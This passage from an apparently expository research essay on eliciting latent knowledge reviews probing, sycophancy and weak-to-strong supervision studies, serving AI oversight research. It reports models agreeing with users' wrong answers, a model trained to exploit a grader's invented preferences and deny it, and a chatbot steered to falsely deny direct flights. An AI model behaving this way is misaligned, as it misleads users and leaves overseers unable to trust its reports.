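The average can also be a poor guide to individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers. The correlation between these rankings and the overall one averaged 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. The large gap between methods suggests that many users had cast too few votes for a reliable ranking, but even the higher figure leaves a lot of individual variation. This is a problem for a reporter that has to imitate one labeler, but not for one trained on majority votes, which only has to predict the typical labeler.

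### Where people go wrong

Language models tend to expect people to be more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's real choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

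Newer models have the same tendency. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues also played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the sample's average choice for everybody (0.28). People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The model's predictions were too close to the choices that would earn the most money, and giving it a two-hour interview with each person didn't help.

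Models' own choices are also often more rational than people's, although a model could choose rationally and still know that people don't. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when it was worth more on average than the safe option and 2.6% when it was worth less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of strategic games, found models to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game's theoretical solution than people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. A labeler's job is mostly about beliefs, because the labeler has to work out what happened from limited evidence.

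The test most like the SmartVault comes from education. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. As in a hacked vault, the model has access to the truth and has to predict whether people will see it. They compared the predictions with difficulty ratings from real test-takers for 4,183 questions on medicine, English and mathematics. The average correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 got 0.34. The more advanced models underestimated the difficulty, and the models' predictions matched one another better than they matched the students' results.

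Li, Chen and colleagues also had the models take the exams. Models told to act as weak students often still answered correctly. The questions that models got wrong were an even poorer guide to what students found difficult than the models' explicit predictions. So the predictions reflect some information about students beyond what the models could infer from their own errors, but not much. All of these models are now more than a year old.

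Predicting that a question is hard is also different from predicting which mistake people will make. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) includes a test where a model has to name the wrong answer that students choose most often. When adding 1/2 and 1/3, for example, many students add the numerators and the denominators and get 2/5. A human simulator would need to predict specific mistakes like this for open questions, but for a yes-or-no question about the diamond, it only has to predict that people will be fooled.

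Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise partly because editing removes errors from books and articles before models train on them. This would fit GPT-3.5's success at predicting human chess moves, since game records preserve every blunder. It would also explain why models are better at predicting mistaken beliefs that people express in writing. People overestimate how rational others are, and models have learned to do the same. When GPT-4o inferred what somebody wanted from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A model may therefore be good at predicting how a labeler would interpret a thief's behavior but bad at predicting whether the labeler would notice a crooked photograph.

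If a world model overestimates how much its labelers notice, a reporter that relies on it will sometimes report that the diamond is gone when the real labelers would have been fooled. As with Omniscient Bias in video generators, this accidental protection would fade as models improved.

### Prompted predictions and trained reporters

These tests all measure what a model can do when prompted. The prompt says whose judgment to predict and what that person has seen, which is much of what a pointer has to specify. A reporter in training gets only labels. The facts may be easier for it to read from the world model than the labeler's likely answer, particularly if the model doesn't work out that answer until prompted. So a model could do well on every test in this section and still give rise to a direct translator.

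Poor predictions don't rule out a human simulator either, because models can often predict better than a given prompt shows. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), adding one sentence telling GPT-5.4 to judge conservatively raised its agreement with human raters from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. Experts scored 0.72 with one another. When Li, Chen and colleagues averaged predictions GPT-5 had made with students of different abilities in mind, the correlation between its predictions and students' difficulties rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Fine-tuning can help more. The smaller model in the study by Park and colleagues went from 69.0% to 75.2% on survey questions after training on other participants' answers, and *Centaur* learned to predict choices in experiments in much the same way.

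Training a reporter on labels is also a kind of fine-tuning on human answers, so it could correct a world model that treats its labelers as too rational, but only if the labels contain mistakes. If the labelers are right about every training episode, a reporter that predicts they will never be fooled fits the data perfectly. Mistaken labels reward a reporter for imitating its labelers and also provide examples of which mistakes to imitate.

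## Probing studies: what models represent about other people's beliefs

A reporter can most easily act as a human simulator when the model already has a feature for the labeler's verdict that the reporter can select. Researchers can't tell from a model's answers to prompts whether it has such a feature, so they train probes on its activations, mostly using stories about fictional characters or conversations with a user. They can often decode what a person believes separately from what is true, but the truth is usually easier to decode in the models they have compared.

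### A false-belief study, step by step

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version she sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. Each version comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and each statement has two labels.

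| Story | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues fed each story and statement to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, without asking it a question. At the end of the text, they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones. They fitted two linear probes to each head's output, one per label, and tested them on held-out examples.

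Probes on many attention heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

These heads probably contain more information than whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the statement if it's true and she saw the swap, or if it's false and she missed it. A linear probe can't work this out from those two facts alone, because no weighted sum of two on-off variables shows whether they match. The network must have done at least some of the combining itself. The truth label is easier, because it depends only on whether the statement names the pitcher's latest contents.

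Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They asked the model what the character believes, gave it two options, and pushed the activations of its most informative heads along various directions as it answered. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
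| Random | 97% | 33% |
| Toward "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% |
| Toward "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% |

Without a push, the model usually answered with the true state of the world, much like the video generators with Omniscient Bias. Pushing toward the character's belief did not help, even though probes could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the truth overpowered the signal for the belief. Pushing along the last direction, which comes from a probe trained on both labels together, doubled accuracy on false beliefs. It also raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what the character would do next, without a new probe for that task.

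In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which it got both versions right only went from 37% to 38%, so the higher accuracy on false beliefs mostly reflects a change in which option the model tended to choose. For Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, which is better evidence that the model was distinguishing characters who saw the change from characters who didn't.

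### Model size and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes for the truth were close to 100% accurate, and reached 95% even on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% on Llama-2 13B and 60% on Pythia 12B. Accuracy was higher on larger models, and fine-tuning for chat added up to 29 percentage points on smaller ones. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the original probes weren't just memorizing examples.

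Small changes to the text made a character's belief harder to read from the model. Probe accuracy fell when Bortoletto and colleagues inserted ten random tokens or a belief statement from another story. It generally fell even when they specified that the belief being tested was the one held at the end of the story, which they had expected to help. Probes for the truth kept at least about 95% accuracy under all these changes. A reporter that relied on a character's belief in one of these models would therefore be less reliable than one that relied on the truth, so training on correct labels would presumably favor the reporter that relied on the truth.

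This advantage may not last. The models are old and small, and they may be better at using beliefs than their unaided answers suggest. With one steering vector added, Llama-2 13B Chat got both versions right for 91% of stories, up from 47%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match people on many tests of reasoning about beliefs, although small changes to a test's format can still make them fail.

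*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also applied this method to LLaVA-Next-Video, a language model that accepts video, and found many attention heads from which a linear probe could read the protagonist's belief. Video input is closer to the SmartVault case than a written story is, but the protagonist is still someone in the scene rather than the model's overseer.

### Working out a belief only when asked

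Even if a model can easily produce a labeler's verdict, that verdict could be missing from its activations. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a mechanism that would have this effect. The researchers gave models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They studied Llama-3 70B most closely and got similar results from two other models.

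As the model processes the story, it attaches markers to each drink that identify its character and container by order, such as "first character" and "second container". When the question arrives, the model uses these markers to find the right drink and only then retrieves its name. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

The researchers tested the account by copying activations between stories. In one example, the correct answer was coffee for the original story and tea for a second story, which mentioned its characters in the opposite order. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the drink in the original story whose position matched that of "tea" in the second, so the activations at that stage contained only a location. When they did it after layer 56, the model answered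 "tea", so it had already retrieved the drink.

A sentence about who can see whom creates another marker, which the model uses to look up what the observed character did. Replacing "cannot observe" with "can observe" in the activations changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink. So the model stores the information needed to derive a belief, but derives the belief only when asked a question. A reporter that reads the activations before any question might find no derived belief, and would have to trigger the lookup itself.

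Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model reports either a belief or the facts. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a capable model can complete both "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is". They found a small set of directions, which they call a slot, that holds the color. Directions that controlled the believed color also controlled the real one, with 87–95% of their usual effect. Another set of directions, which they call a router, is active at the end of the query and selects which of the two colors the model reports. Splicing in the belief router from a different sentence made the model report the believed color every time, and splicing in the reality router made it report the real one.

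Selecting a belief therefore looks about as easy as selecting the truth, at least once the model has a query to answer. That supports the earlier argument that $T$ could be close to $P$ for a model that represents both in human terms. The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer from what somebody saw, and a labeler's beliefs would be of this kind. When the query named neither Anna nor the facts, as in "The cup is", the models gave the true color 75–100% of the time, so a reporter that added nothing to the query would probably default to the truth.

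In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads respond to false beliefs and to outdated records that don't involve minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared the belief of a person who missed a change, a photograph taken before the change, and an outdated copy of a list in Python code. The effects of individual heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. Pushing these heads along a direction derived from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than a direction derived from beliefs did. The transfer was weaker when the target was photographs or code, and Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional heads that handle only beliefs.

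This makes it harder to isolate a model of people, which both McCarter's detector and the two-headed scheme need to do. If the same heads compare a person's belief, a photograph and a program's memory with the current facts, deleting those heads would damage much more than the model of people. A reporter could also learn to track "what the footage shows" separately from "what is there" without representing any viewer. In the SmartVault, it would give the same wrong answer as a reporter that does represent a viewer.

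In their main experiments, neither Steele and colleagues nor Sahin and colleagues studied how a model selects one believer out of several. A pointer to a particular labeler would have to make that selection.

### What models represent about the user

A chatbot's user is more like an overseer than a character is, because users judge the chatbot's answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2 Chat 13B. Language models wrote the training conversations by playing users with assigned attributes.

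The researchers trained two sets of probes. The reading probes used activations from the end of an appended sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and the control probes used activations from the end of the user's last message. The researchers then pushed the activations along each probe's direction and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers to 30 questions changed to suit the new attribute.

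| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

In one case, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After researchers shifted its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed no direct flights were available. The reading probes predicted every attribute more accurately but were less effective at changing the answers, so the direction that best predicts an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most affects the model's output.

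The accuracies themselves are weak evidence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared published probes with a floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as counts of short sequences of words or letters. The useful quantity is the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

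For the user attributes, a text classifier set the floor at 92–98% accuracy, and no reading probe was clearly above it. The floor was this high because the role-played users had made their attributes obvious. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies can't establish or rule out an internal representation of the user. The steering results are more informative because a text classifier can't change what the chatbot answers.

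Survey experiments by Park and colleagues showed that demographics are also a poor guide to a person's judgments. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers a wider set of 13 attributes, including the user's apparent intent and what it calls epistemic stance. Those could help predict what a user would accept as true, but they aren't the user's verdict on a particular answer.

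### When the user states an opinion

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, include the user's opinion in the prompt. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

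*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters come to adopt a user's wrong answer. The researchers took multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, layer by layer, to find where this restored the correct answer.

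In Llama-3.1 8B, the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few early attention heads carried the opinion, and probes on them could decode the user's preferred answer but largely not the correct one. Later heads retrieved the answer. To check that the early heads weren't part of ordinary retrieval, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion. The swap changed the model's output in the same way but involved only the later heads.

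Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads in Llama were the same for open-ended trivia questions, so they weren't just tracking option letters. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer, presumably because there was no stated answer to copy.

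*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) followed a Llama model's preference through its layers and found that the model never strongly favored the correct answer when an opinion was present. The later heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues studied also carried the user's answer. These results suggest that a sycophantic model in this setting does not settle on the right answer and then hide it. A reporter that read only the end of the prompt could therefore find the user's answer where the correct one would otherwise be. Disabling the opinion heads restored many correct answers, so the network still had what it needed to answer correctly. In Maia-2, by contrast, the best move stayed readable even when the network predicted a blunder.

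These experiments show that a model can replace its own answer with a person's opinion, as a human simulator does. But the early heads copy that opinion from the prompt. The experiments don't show that a model can infer what a labeler would think when nobody has stated it, which a human simulator has to do.

A user's opinion is also evidence about the answer, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes prompts that attribute the same wrong answer to the user, an expert, or a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. If a model follows sources in proportion to their reliability, its agreement with users may be partly ordinary updating on evidence in the prompt.

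### Truth or common belief

Several research groups have trained probes on lists of true and false statements and found a direction that separates them. Most true statements on such lists are also widely accepted, so the direction might represent "people believe this" instead of "this is true". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists this as a limitation because language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Its probes probably capture the overlap between truth and common belief. A reporter trained on correct labels would have the same ambiguity.

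Garg's floors rule out the simpler explanation that the probes only pick up wording. A text classifier trained on statements comparing numbers was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published truth probes reached 97%, so $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) \approx 0.94$. But correct translations are as widely accepted as correct arithmetic, so a direction that represents common belief rather than truth would transfer just as well.

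Separating truth from common belief requires false statements that people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses claims that people of a past era accepted but that are now known to be wrong. A probe that separated these from claims that were false even by the standards of the era had a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. The model seems to represent whether people of the time would have endorsed a claim, separately from what the truth probe measures.

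This is some of the best evidence that a language model can distinguish the truth from a group's beliefs. It also means something like a group's verdict is linearly readable, so a reporter could learn to use it. The study lists a few reasons for caution. Its truth probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is, and they may behave differently on plausible falsehoods than on the simple statements they were trained on. Past errors are also a fairly easy case, because modern text corrects them. If nearly everybody makes a mistake today, a model's training text would mostly repeat it.

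A probe might also find what the model itself treats as true, which is what a direct translator should report. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) favors this reading because truth probes did poorly at identifying errors in models' own answers but did predict when a model would retract an answer.

Tests of this idea can easily leave out the most useful cases, where the model's own belief is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently over five attempts when acting as a helpful assistant. It then checks whether probes can recover that answer while the model plays a character who denies it. This separates the model's belief from the character's. But the test drops every question the model gets wrong by default, so it can't show whether the probes detect what the model believes or what is true.

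The readings of truth probes also don't quite amount to a set of consistent beliefs. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that probes on large models were accurate and that pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, but the readings were only moderately coherent.

### What a new reporter would pick up

A probe's accuracy shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. For example, Steele and colleagues found that a probe on the word for the cup's color classified the color as a belief or a fact with 100% accuracy. But the slot that held the color at that word had nearly the same effect on both kinds of answer. The model chose between them later, at the end of the query, so relying on the probe would have meant looking for the mechanism in the wrong place.

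Steering provides stronger evidence, but a large enough intervention can change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Removing a direction from an otherwise unaltered run is a better test of whether the model uses that direction. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

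Even a removal experiment doesn't show whether a new reporter would use a feature. A model may use a representation of someone's belief to answer questions about that person, while a reporter trained on labels relies on the truth. The reporter could also rely on a feature that the model never uses, since training only requires the feature to predict the labels.

Researchers could use Noor's story to test whether a probe follows the truth or her belief. They would train the probe only on versions in which she sees the swap, so that the two always match, and then apply it to versions in which she misses the swap. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on both versions, so the labels determined what each probe would find. Their results suggest that a probe on most of Mistral's heads would follow the truth, because those heads contain little else. On heads that contain both the truth and her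 belief, the outcome would depend on details of training. For instance, weight decay favors whichever feature varies more strongly, because the probe can use it with smaller weights.

A labeler's verdict would be harder to detect than Noor's belief, because the story describes what Noor saw but doesn't mention a labeler. Researchers have come closer to that case by probing models during training for representations of graders. Experiments with planted labelers, whose errors researchers choose in advance, directly test which feature a new reporter learns.

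## Controlled experiments: learning from labelers with known errors

Researchers can directly test whether a reporter copies its labelers by choosing which mistakes the labelers make. They train a reporter on answers from a labeler with known errors, then check how it answers the questions the labeler gets wrong. The labeler is usually a small model or a simple rule, since it's hard to know when people are wrong about questions too difficult for them. In these experiments, reporters tend to copy predictable mistakes, but they often correct unpredictable ones.

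### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model to label data for a strong one. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the best performance they could expect. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

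$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

PGR is 0 for a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly and 1 for a student that does as well as it would have if all its labels had been correct.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were closer in size. It was about 0.1 when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. The "correct" labels in that task are human judgments, so even a perfect student would be predicting which answers people prefer.

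To measure imitation, Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time. A student that always answers correctly will agree with it on 70% of questions. If a student agrees on 85%, it must be repeating at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, the agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

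Students also picked up more of their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

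Most surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. If a supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, a truthful student loses about 0.88 bits per label by the earlier formula for errors in labels, so 10,000 labels would give a perfect imitator an advantage of about 8,800 bits. The large students still left many mistakes uncopied, so either a small model's mistakes take a lot of information to describe, or a short fine-tuning run doesn't find the description.

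Burns and colleagues reduced imitation further by adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The term helped less, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

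Fine-tuning on flawed labels can even make correct answers easier to extract from a network's activations. Linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original models' final activations, and 78% accurate after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. As with the chess network that imitated weak players, the outputs repeated some mistakes while the activations still contained better answers.

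Later work mostly supports these findings but suggests a smaller effect of size. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), agreement between student and supervisor also fell as students grew, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 under ordinary training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to avoid training too long on weak labels. But stopping early isn't a complete solution, because *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a regression setting, brief training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth as data grows. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak supervisors still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

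Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks, using the confidence term. They looked separately at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student would have answered correctly if trained on correct labels. The weakly supervised student was right on 71.9% of these. The tasks have only two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%.

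Students improved less on tasks where they and their supervisors had made similar mistakes before training. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Some of what looks like copying may therefore be mistakes the student would have made anyway. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If similar mistakes cause the smaller gains, which a correlation can't establish, future models may correct one another's labels less well than the 2023 results suggest.

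### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether a student's behavior depends on how easily it can predict its supervisor's mistakes. They ran a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and recorded its activations. The supervisors and students were linear probes on these activations. Each supervisor could use only the first $k$ activations. Its student could use those and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions and the students on the supervisors' answers to another 13,000.

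These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the data was limited and the training method slightly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped just enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The students were now substantially more accurate than their labels. A student can't predict random flips, so the best it can do is learn the underlying pattern. It can't agree with new labels of the same kind more often than those labels are correct.

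For the mixed case, they trained the student on labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations, after flipping some of the labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had filtered out the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

Label accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a student can learn, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and somebody flips a random tenth of its answers. The resulting labels are 74% accurate, and a student that filters out the noise will be right 80% of the time, however much data it gets. If somebody instead flips a random 26% of correct labels, the result is also 74% accurate, but with enough of these labels the student can approach the highest accuracy it is capable of. By the same reasoning, a developer who averages over many labelers can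 remove careless slips, but not errors caused by a false camera feed that fools all of them.

They found the same pattern in full fine-tuning. For each language task, they made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. Some sets were wrong on random examples, some on the longest or shortest prompts, and some on the examples where a well-trained strong model was least confident or most confidently correct. Students' PGR varied widely between these sets. Errors on the longest prompts follow a very simple rule, and students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

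In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") and asked what the student thought. This table compares the average PGR with and without the added sentence.

| Training method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that state the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
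| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

When the student could read the labeler's verdict in the prompt, it copied the verdict. In terms of the earlier argument about pointer size, the prompt had shrunk the pointer to almost nothing. The confidence term, which had worked well before, now helped on only a few tasks.

Copying was easy in this test, but it also fit the training labels perfectly, whereas telling the truth did not. Christiano's original worry was about training sets in which every label is correct, so only ease favors imitation. To test that, researchers could state a correct verdict in every training prompt and a wrong one in some test prompts. If students still copied the wrong verdicts, ease alone would explain the copying.

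### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues warn that their main experiments may be too optimistic because of what they call imitation saliency. The student models had learned from text written mostly by people. Representing how people judge things helps predict such text, but representing how a small language model judges things hardly helps. Human labels might therefore be much easier to imitate than a small model's labels, and a student trained on them might improve on them less.

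Whether this is right depends on how well models represent people's mistakes. Current models often predict that people will be more rational than they are. Such a model wouldn't already contain a copy of its labelers' errors, although it could have most of what it needs to build one.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating students to test tutoring methods, suggests that building one is feasible. As in the earlier exam tests, models told to play students tend to answer too well, but explicitly modeling a learner's behavior produces mistakes closer to the learner's own. For instance, to predict that a student will wrongly average two speeds, a model needs to know the correct method and where this student departs from it. Knowing the correct method therefore helps the model predict mistakes, even though it makes the model answer too well in role-play.

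A second limitation makes the main results look too good. Text on the internet contains correct answers to many test questions, which may have made the truth unusually easy for the students to recover. To check this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs for two vision networks that had trained only on unlabeled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The better network reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, for a PGR of 0.42. The other had a PGR of 0.58. Neither network had previously trained on text or labels, so they are closer to a world model without an overseer model, and both still ended up well above AlexNet's accuracy.

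### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In the experiments so far, fine-tuning usually changed the whole student. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained small probes on models they had taught to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he calls a film or product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

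Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They compared each probe's AUROC with a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's labels, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When they trained the probe only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 (floor 0.53, ceiling 0.87). So a probe could often find the correct answer while the model was giving a wrong one.

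Probes on middle layers kept giving correct answers, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to whatever answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe during training.

Several quantities match on Alice's prompts, so the probe trained on those prompts could have learned any of them. Here is what the probe would output for each possibility on questions where Bob is wrong.

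| What the probe might have found | Alice's prompts (training) | Bob's prompts (test) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Correct | Correct |
| The model's coming output | Correct | Wrong |
| What Alice would say | Correct | Correct |

Testing the probe on Bob's prompts rules out that it tracks the model's output, but not that it tracks Alice's answer instead of the truth, because Alice never makes a mistake. This is a real concern because some prompts ask whether Alice or Bob thinks that a city is the capital of its region. It still seems more likely that the probe tracks the truth, since Bob's prompts don't mention Alice and the models had presumably learned many of the answers before they were trained on her. To check, researchers could adapt the test proposed for Noor's story by teaching a model that Alice errs on certain questions and leaving those questions out of the probe's training.

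The reverse experiment is less encouraging, because probes trained on Bob's labels also didn't switch to the model's output when the name changed to Alice. This suggests they had learned Bob's rule and kept applying it. Probes can apparently read both the truth and a mistaken labeler's rule from these models whichever name is in the prompt, and the labels determine which one a probe learns.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a language model that carries a compressed memory forward instead of looking back at earlier words. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again did well on Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC above 0.70. The result therefore holds for more than one architecture, but it depends on the wording of the prompts. In one of the original models, the average share of the gap recovered fell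 from 63% to 41% when varied prompts replaced a single template.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a more elaborate reporter on a larger model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented preferences of a fictional grader and to deny doing so. The reporter was a small set of extra weights that were switched on after the model had answered and made it review its own response. The best version flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited an invented preference and cleared 95.3% of the others. When asked without the extra weights, the model never admitted to any exploitation. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses flagged 46.1%.

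Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled the reporter's training examples, none of which involved the invented preferences. A reporter that only imitated its labeler's judgment would presumably have missed many cases, since half weren't apparent to an outside reader. This is good evidence that a reporter can report things its labeler couldn't have known. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of several prompts. They also worked hard to keep examples in which the labeler could reliably tell what the model had done, which real labelers often can't.

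### Planted opinions

If mistakes come from the labels, one solution might be to train a reporter without any. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth probe by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes each yes-or-no question and makes two versions, $x^+$ with "yes" added and $x^-$ with "no" added. It then trains a probe $p$ on the model's activations to minimize

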